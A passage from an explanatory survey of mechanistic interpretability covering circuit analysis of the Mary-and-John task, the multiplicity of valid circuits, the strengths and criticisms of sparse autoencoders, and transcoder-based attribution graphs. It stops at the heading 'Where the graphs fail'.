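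For natural tasks, the reference circuits come from human researchers and have gaps of their own. Agreement with them shows that an algorithm can reproduce earlier work, which is useful but doesn't show that it finds what the model computes. The Mary-and-John circuit is also now so well known that an AI agent that appears to rediscover it may simply remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, lists heads by number and refers to published work on it. GPT-5 wrongly credits that work to Anthropic; Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and UC Berkeley.

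### When the prompt changes

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces the two names and the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they added the same sentence with "John" in place of "Mary".

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
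|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was right, and the control rules out the extra sentence alone as the cause. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the faithfulness score, because Wang and colleagues did not use these sentences to find the circuit. They admit, though, that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

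The same result also shows that the model uses some information that the explanation leaves out. With both names repeated, the rule of crossing out repeated names leaves no answer, yet the model still preferred the correct name in about 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these prompts, a pattern absent from their original prompts, but they did not work out its implications.

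Patching the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from prompts with longer openings into the normal prompts left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56 before. The position signal therefore seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their place in the text.

Changing the model is a harder test. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these did not attend to the two names. The larger model may solve the same task in a more complicated way.

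### Many circuits for one behaviour

The 13-head and 26-head circuits both reproduce most of the model's behaviour, but the smaller is contained in the larger, so they hardly contradict each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that do contradict each other, using networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

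Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they analysed it in two ways.

In one study, researchers searched a network for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron in these circuits so that the operation always matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 such interpretations on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations for one network.

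Their other approach started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons altered the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step altered the algorithm's result. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each. A perfect score on this causal test therefore did not show which of the two algorithms the network was running.

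Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a network that classifies handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

None of these networks is a transformer, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models. Some of the circuits may also differ only trivially, for instance by one unneeded neuron. But Méloux and colleagues ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why, and their tests are similar to those researchers use on language models.

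How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that reliably helps them do so, and two incompatible ones may work equally well on familiar inputs. The two may give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, such as prompts that repeat both names, so testing the model on those inputs is a practical way to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

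## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

The circuits in the last section consist mostly of attention heads, because heads are built into the transformer. If models store features in superposition, a head will often mix several features, which limits how precise any circuit built from heads can be. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to use the activations to learn parts that mix fewer features. In 2023 and 2024 researchers scaled them from a one-layer model to GPT-4. In March 2025 Google DeepMind, which had published a large collection of SAEs, announced that it was giving the method lower priority after disappointing results.

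### When superposition pays

The case for SAEs rests largely on small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Each network took a list x of artificial features, compressed it into a shorter list h, and tried to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ is used to recover each feature along its direction, and b is a learned offset. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the researchers had designated as important.

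The three directions in the first section, spaced 120 degrees apart, are one possible choice of W. With b = 0, this network recovers a single active feature exactly. When A and B are active together, it outputs both at half strength, as (½, ½, 0), and when all three are active, it outputs zero for each.

A network could avoid this error by giving A and B perpendicular directions and not storing C. Which layout is better depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose every feature has strength 1 when present. The triangle then has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are present, 3 when all three are, and 0 otherwise. The network without C has a squared error of 1 whenever C is present.

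| Chance that a feature is absent | Inputs with two or three features | Average error, triangle | Average error, C not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

When features are common, the triangle is slightly worse. When each is absent 99% of the time, it is more than sixty times better.

The trained networks followed the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave one network five features to store in two numbers. When the features were not sparse, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The switch from ignoring a feature to storing it was abrupt. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, because they had no way to filter out the interference.

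Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry occurred only in their toy models. Those models were also much easier to study because the experimenters had chosen the features and could check whether a network had stored them, while nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

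An SAE starts from the activations alone and has to work out both the directions and the strengths. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of strengths, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the columns of W_dec in those strengths to give ĥ, an approximation of h. These columns are the dictionary entries. Training minimises

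loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few entries at low strength, with λ setting the balance. The columns must have a fixed length. Otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

Even an SAE with the right dictionary can misread an activation. Suppose the dictionary's columns are A, B and C from the triangle, and the encoder reads along the same three directions. When A and B are both present, it again returns (½, ½, 0) and reconstructs only half of the activation. A slower algorithm that searches for the exact combination with the smallest total of coefficients finds the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). No choice of weights and offsets lets the one-step encoder get all the one-feature and two-feature cases right. The overlaps in a language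 model should be smaller than in this example. Still, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also treats encoder error as a problem separate from a wrong dictionary.

The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If one feature is present at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. This shrinkage is the main reason for the newer variants, which control sparsity in other ways.

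| Variant | How it limits the number of active entries | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (L1) | Penalises the sum of the strengths | Shrinks the strengths |
| Gated | Decides separately whether an entry is active and how strongly | Still has a penalty to tune |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry and leaves values above it unchanged | Needs the most tuning |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest strengths for each activation | Uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs |
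| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, k per activation on average | Needs a fixed threshold once training is over |
| Matryoshka | Nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the small ones must also reconstruct h | Can miss some very common features |

Suppose two activations have candidate strengths of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.1, 0). With k = 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 from the first and 0.6 and 0.1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first and one from the second.

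All variants can waste part of the dictionary on "dead" entries that are almost never active. Barez and colleagues put the share at 10–50% in a poorly tuned SAE.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The dictionaries in their main comparison had twice as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions, or 1,024 for the smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a description of a feature based on passages where the feature was active. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

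SAE features scored well above random directions, single entries of the residual stream, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This lead shrank with depth. Independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and there was almost no difference in the final layer. The absolute scores were modest, although the paper's title calls the features "highly interpretable". The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

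Cunningham and colleagues also ran causal tests. On prompts like the Mary-and-John sentences, they replaced some feature strengths with those from a prompt with a different name. They needed to replace fewer SAE features than principal components to shift the model's output by the same amount. When they removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the logit of "s", the natural next token in a word like "let's", fell the most.

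Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. They trained dictionaries of various sizes, the largest with many thousands of entries, on a one-layer transformer, and reported features for DNA sequences, legal text and other recognisable patterns. People rated the features, and the researchers tested those for a few simple concepts more strictly. For DNA, they calculated how likely a passage was to be a random string of DNA letters and compared this with the feature's activity.

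*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), also from Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to tens of millions of entries. Its best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at a very high strength, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

Anthropic had judged such features mostly by looking at passages on which they were active. Its informal notes from July 2024, *Circuits Updates*, point out that this measures specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, but not sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. If a bridge feature is active on 100 passages and 95 of them are about the bridge, its specificity is 95%. If the full set of texts contains 1,000 passages about the bridge, its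 sensitivity is 9.5%.

To estimate sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, Anthropic had Claude rate how relevant four concepts were to each of 160,000 short passages. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. For the other three concepts, Anthropic's descriptions did not quite fit the features, and there was some evidence that several features together represented one broad topic.

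According to the same notes, the dictionaries leave out many features. One SAE had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, yet Claude could answer questions about the city's street corners and small coffee shops. Chris Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare, and thought the method might never find some of them.

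In June 2024 OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues) scaled TopK SAEs to millions of entries and applied them to GPT-4. Outsiders could not repeat that experiment, because GPT-4's weights are not public. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was more useful to them because it provided hundreds of trained JumpReLU SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Much of the later criticism became possible because anyone could download SAEs like these and test them.

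### General features with gaps

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on which letter a word starts with, a question with obvious right answers. Some SAEs had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Barez and colleagues give an example of a more specific feature absorbing this general one. On the word "short", the "starts with S" feature may stay inactive, while a feature for "short" itself is active and carries part of the "starts with S" direction.

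A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lower its loss by merging two features when one always implies the other. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate entries reconstruct the activation at a total strength of 2. A single entry halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Since "short" always starts with S, merging them lowers the penalty on total strength without reducing accuracy. Training an SAE for longer is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

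Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the same concept. If the probe responds strongly to "short" but the SAE feature does not, and another active SAE feature has a direction similar to the probe's, absorption is the likely cause. This test requires knowing which concept to check. Someone relying on a feature for "the user is asking about weapons" might not find out that it doesn't activate for one particular weapon.

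When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one feature may split into several, an effect called feature splitting. A feature for "bank" may usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Less usefully, it may split into features that respond to the word "bank" in any context.

Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce absorption by training a small inner dictionary to work without the narrower features. A reasonable defence of ordinary SAEs is that the information that "short" starts with S is still in the list of strengths, in the entry for "short", and the mistake is to treat one entry as a complete detector. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise argue that an inactive entry doesn't mean the information is absent. But this defence gives up much of what made SAEs attractive, which was that a person could find a concept in one place.

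### Different dictionaries from the same data

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, which should hardly matter if the SAE recovers the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, matched up the most similar features, and found large differences. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, easily described features are fairly stable, but rare ones vary a lot, including many that an SAE might find and a person would not think to look for.

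Mathematics gives some reason to expect SAEs to have trouble recovering the right entries. An SAE has to learn its dictionary as well as identify the active entries, and a classical guarantee covers the easier problem in which the dictionary is already known. If k entries are active at once, a suitable algorithm recovers the right ones provided that no two entries in the dictionary overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1), where overlap is the size of their dot product when every entry has length 1. The limit is 1/3 for two active entries, and the vectors in the triangle exceed it with an overlap of 0.5. The limit falls to 0.026 for 20 active entries.

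Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this harder problem on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.1, well above what the guarantee covers. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

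When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%. Almost all the features recovered in this case were common ones. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, so this standard measure did not show the difference in recovery.

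TopK's near-perfect score shows that recovery is possible well outside the classical guarantee, but that score may depend on the favourable settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial experiment in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues made the features in their test occur independently of one another, unlike real features. They argue that a more realistic test could only be harder. That seems likely but isn't certain, because the structure of language might also help an SAE.

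### Curves cut into pieces

The most interesting defence of SAEs from 2026 is that a model's features may not be single directions. In some models, for example, the activations for days of the week form a loop, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday, so no single direction corresponds to "day of the week".

Suppose such a loop is a circle of radius 1. An SAE can reconstruct every point on it with four entries pointing north, east, south and west. The north-east point needs 0.71 of north and 0.71 of east, a total strength of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced entries, no point needs more than 1.08. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the extra entries lower the sparsity penalty, so training favors cutting the circle into smaller pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found a small effect of this kind in SAEs trained on a circle,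 but warned that a large SAE might divide up common curves with entries it could have used for rarer features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They collected activations for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, including temperatures, colours, years and days, and found curved shapes in layer 19. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

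An SAE could represent a curve efficiently with a small group of entries that are active along its whole length, or it could assign a separate entry to each stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant entries covering overlapping stretches. On the curve for calendar years, some entries tracked the last digit and were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

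This could explain several of the complaints about SAEs. There are many equally good ways to divide a circle, so two training runs can produce different entries for the same shape. Strengthening one entry pushes the activation off the curve, which may be why steering with single features is unreliable. A label written for one piece can also miss what the pieces have in common. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative findings arise because reading one direction at a time doesn't suit the geometry, not because the SAEs themselves have failed.

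The argument plausibly explains how two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, but a measurement of how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from curves would be stronger evidence. The argument also can't explain the failures on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where every feature was a single direction.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to regroup related entries. They used a statistical model from physics to identify entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each entry is. The method regrouped the entries for temperature, colour and political bias without prior information about those groups. It also found a curve that the researchers had not known about, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Still, they call this kind of regrouping unreliable because some entries respond to several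 things at once. They want new tools that look for shapes from the start.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Readable features were the main evidence that SAEs worked. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs also produce such features from a network that has learned nothing from text. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in several settings the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model.

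A random network still turns each word into its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for "the" or for a group of words that appear in the same contexts, and a language model can describe that feature. The result does not show that a trained model's features are meaningless, because an average score does not measure how abstract the features are, and a detector for one word may score as well as a detector for sarcasm. But a high score alone is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

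Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. A "frozen decoder" fixes the dictionary entries at random directions and trains only the rest of the SAE. A "frozen encoder" fixes the directions that determine when each entry is active. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets entries move during training but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 entries.

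| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given here | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with the single best feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | not given here | 0.70 | 0.65 |
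| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

For the second test, GPT-4o mini described 200 features and then had to distinguish passages that activated a feature from random ones. Guessing would score 0.5. An example of the fourth test is making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is a generous reading of their table. The close matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

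The concept-detection result is more damaging, because a dictionary of fixed random directions detected concepts as well as a trained one. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept such as positive sentiment by chance. A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a "deception feature" and finds one may also have found a chance match.

These experiments also suggest another reason why seeds matter. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that the entries of ordinary SAEs stay near their random starting points while the loss quickly levels off. If so, SAEs with different starting points would end up with different dictionaries, whatever the shape of the model's features. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and describe the paper as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on the method. A new SAE that clearly beat the frozen versions would have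 better evidence behind it than existing ones do.

### Competition from simpler methods

By early 2025, several groups had tested whether SAEs were useful for practical tasks despite their imperfect dictionaries. The SAEs usually performed worse than older methods that needed less compute.

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. Subtracting one average activation from another, which is also how a steering vector is produced, was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

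CLaS-Bench, a later benchmark, measures how well steering methods make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering with a difference of ordinary activations scored 84.5, while the same procedure applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The best settings for the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

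*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. Most SAE feature values are zero, which could help a probe when labels are few, noisy or unbalanced, or when the test data differ from the training data. In tests covering all of these conditions, SAE probes did better on some datasets but gave no consistent improvement over good probes on the raw activations.

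How well SAE probes compare with ordinary probes depends a lot on which ordinary probe is used. An SAE probe that pools features over a whole passage looks strong compared with a probe that reads only the last token. Most of that advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe combine information from all tokens too. Other researchers have reported that SAE classifiers beat last-token probes on Gemma models. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of comparison may not explain the whole disagreement between studies, which also differed in their data and in how they selected features.

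Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It had tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and found that ordinary linear probes did better, including on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team said it would give basic research on SAEs lower priority. This carried particular weight because the team had produced Gemma Scope and two of the variants in the table above, Gated and JumpReLU. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, with SAEs for the Gemma 3 models.

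Defenders reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, and that the negative results mostly concern acting on known ones. A researcher training a probe needs labelled examples and must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and produces a long list of candidate concepts, some of which may be surprising. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, recommending supervised methods for known targets and SAEs for exploration.

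Bhalla and colleagues mention SAEs that helped to debug deployed language models and to suggest biological markers that a model trained on epigenetic data had learned. Developers have also used SAEs in audits before release.

This is a good defence, and it makes some of the criticisms less serious. If a researcher finds a candidate feature with an SAE and then confirms it by other means, it matters little that another seed would have missed it. Absorption also matters less, since a feature with gaps can still draw attention to a concept. The results with random dictionaries remain a problem, because frozen SAEs also produced features with sensible labels, such as one for words about kindness. Candidates therefore need to be tested on fresh data or with an intervention, and the share that pass would be a fairer measure of SAEs than most of the benchmarks. The absence of a concept from the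 dictionary also doesn't establish that the model lacks it.

### Which of the first claims stand

Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons or other standard directions, and this still holds for the small models and layers they tested. Their stronger claim, that it is possible to "resolve superposition" in language models, does not hold. No test has confirmed that an SAE recovers a language model's own features, and most kinds of SAE failed to recover known features in artificial data. Barez and colleagues now advise researchers to present an SAE's features as one workable approximation among several.

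Anthropic and OpenAI showed that sparse autoencoders can be used on very large models. Neither company had evidence that the resulting dictionaries were complete, and within two months of publishing its paper, Anthropic said its own dictionary was far from complete.

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment holds up as a causal result. The model's behaviour changed because the researchers changed that feature. How cleanly an experiment of this kind isolates a feature depends on a detail that Lamsiyah and colleagues set out. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so swapping h for an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. The cleaner edit adds only the intended change:

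h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the original and edited strengths. Cunningham and colleagues had already used this form in 2023. As with any steering vector, the experiment is stronger evidence that the direction can make a model talk about the bridge than that the model normally uses that direction when it does.

Some researchers have started to change the model instead of the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model so that its activations become sparse combinations of dictionary entries, in one case with the entries kept close to perpendicular. This meets the conditions under which dictionary learning can recover the right features, and the models keep most of their performance. However, the altered model's features may not be the ones the original used.

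## Attribution graphs, 2024 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how the model got from those features to the ones a layer later. That step passes through an MLP, whose thousands of neurons each mix many features. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt, and how they led to the answer. Anthropic published the best-known examples in March 2025. The method replaces the MLPs with networks that are easier to read, so a graph is reliable only to the extent that the replacements match the originals.

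### Transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses an imaginary case to show why a result for one input doesn't reveal the general rule. Suppose patching shows that, on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the MLP. English surnames might activate the later feature too, and on other prompts the Polish surname feature might have no effect on it.

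Their solution, the transcoder, has the same form as a basic SAE, including the sparsity penalty, but a different target:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature strengths. The transcoder has to produce the MLP's output instead of reproducing x.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of feature 1 on feature 2 in a later layer, at the same token, is then

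influence = z₁ × (d₁ · e₂)

Feature 1's strength, z₁, depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same for every prompt. If z₁ is 2 and the dot product is 0.6, feature 1 contributes 1.2 to the input of feature 2. A similar formula gives the influence that passes through an attention head to another token.

The fixed part lets researchers study a feature without looking at any text. Comparing the feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate it directly. One feature in GPT-2 small probably responds to Eastern European surnames, since its top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

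Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether the new target made features harder to understand by blindly inspecting 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of a Pythia model. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favour either. Transcoders were also about as sparse and accurate as SAEs, or better, on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

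### A stand-in for every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The reconstructed output of the third MLP, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths at the first three layers, and each matrix W holds the decoder vectors from one layer to another.

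Cross-layer transcoders shorten attribution graphs, because models often repeat a piece of information over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also appeared to reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

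Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They built replacement models by swapping the MLPs for transcoder features and keeping the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may well differ. Reconstruction was less accurate for Haiku, with a normalised error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though more features were active per token (235 compared with 88).

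### Drawing the graph

A replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer. The researchers therefore repair it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its activations.
2. At each layer and token, measure the gap between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction, and add the gap back as an "error node".
3. Hold two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, meaning the shares that each head gives to earlier tokens, and the factors that rescale the residual stream.
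4. Compute the direct influence of every active feature, input token and error node on later features and on the output.
5. Remove the parts that have little influence on the answer.

After step 3, the repaired model's output exactly matches the original's on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the repaired model to an approximation of a function near one point, which can be good at that point and poor elsewhere.

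With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 0.5 from a "capital" feature and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 1.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, the total exceeds it and the feature is active at strength 1.5. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. No arrows lead into an error node, so a path traced backwards ends if it reaches one.

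Pruning also has to count indirect influence. The method scales the absolute sizes of the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. "Texas" then provides 1.2/1.9, or 63%, of the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature provides half of the input to the final answer, the path from "Texas" through "Austin" carries about 32% of the influence on the answer. Each node's score is the sum of all such paths from it to the answer, and pruning keeps the highest-scoring nodes.

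The default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers therefore group similar features by hand into "supernodes", and the simple diagrams in the published papers show these groups. Two researchers might group the same features differently.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

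*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then recall its capital.

The graph showed both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general, including "Austin". The shortcut doesn't depend on the "Texas" step.

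Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model named something other than a capital.

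In the most persuasive test, the researchers took a group of "California" features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but they required a stronger intervention.

This is good evidence that the model can work out a capital from an internal representation of the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. The test doesn't measure how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two-step route rather than the memorised link. Like steering, it may also create unnatural activations.

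Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

### Rhymes and sums

In another example, Haiku had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting the feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

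The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

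Interventions only partly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added final digits of 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have changed the answer to 92, but the model answered 91.

More surprisingly, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The researchers had found the feature using plain sums, so its predictable effect on a citation is good evidence that the model reuses the same addition step.

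### Where the graphs fail

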